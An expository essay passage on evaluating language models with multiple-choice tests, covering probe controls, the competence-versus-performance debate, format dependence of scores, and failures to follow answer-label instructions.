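*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses controls that would also suit a probe. The system leaves a language model unchanged and trains a separate component to choose an answer from the model's internal vectors. One baseline ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data. It scored 28.1% on the 3,842 test questions, so a trained component has to beat that figure before it shows any understanding of the question. Another control pairs each question with the options from a different question. Accuracy should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the component is relying on the options alone.

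The other danger is that the model contains the information but never uses it, which may be true of the early signal for the winning option that Wong and colleagues found. So after finding a signal, the evaluator should change it and check whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, the model uses the signal to make its choice. Otherwise, the signal shows only that the information exists, which may be enough for a researcher studying what a model learned in training but doesn't help someone who wants an answer from it.

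### What should count as incapable?

Researchers disagree about whether a model that has the knowledge but can't express it should count as capable. Psychologists have long distinguished competence (what someone knows or can do in principle) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion).

Hu and Frank argue that tests should try to measure competence. A test is valid if it measures what its designers want to measure, and failing it doesn't always mean that the ability is absent. They reject the idea that reducing task demands makes a test lenient. Using larger numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic harder, but turning the sums into word problems also requires reading, so a low score could reflect poor reading. On this view, the ability to match an answer to its letter is as irrelevant to a science test as handwriting.

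Other researchers regard failure to use a simple format as a real lack of ability. Liu, Zheng and colleagues write that a model whose answers depend heavily on format is hard to rely on and to evaluate. They also found that training on multiple-choice questions alone mostly improved multiple-choice scores and hardly made answers more consistent across formats. Training on all four formats raised the share of questions that GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, solved in every format from 12.1% to 19.6%. A high multiple-choice score after multiple-choice training is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will do in other formats.

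*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) treats following simple instructions about answer labels as a separate skill to measure. Phi-3 models with 3.8 and 14 billion parameters scored near 0% when the options had certain unusual labels. Missing knowledge can't explain this, since guessing among the permitted labels would have scored above zero. Mistral 7B's score with Roman numerals rose by 15 to 30 points from one version to the next, though its size didn't change. The models had a real problem following instructions, which better training could reduce.

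Anyone arguing that a model has hidden competence needs to limit how much help a test may give, because with enough training or a powerful enough probe, an evaluator could find "hidden knowledge" in almost any model. It also isn't always obvious which answer format demands less of a model. Hu and Frank mention a study in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately confusing.

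Those who judge models by performance can't easily defend multiple-choice tests as a measure of usefulness. Liu, Zheng and colleagues observe that real users seldom ask multiple-choice questions. A model that writes "iron" when someone asks about the Earth's core has served that user well, even if it would have chosen the wrong letter.

Much of the disagreement arises because some people are asking what the model has learned, while others are asking whether it will answer correctly when asked in a particular way. A developer choosing training data needs to know what the model has learned. So does an evaluator looking for dangerous knowledge, because a malicious user can ask in another format or train the model briefly. A company that wants a small model to fill in forms should test it on those forms. A claim that small models *cannot* do something is about what they have learned, so a low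 letter score alone does not support it.
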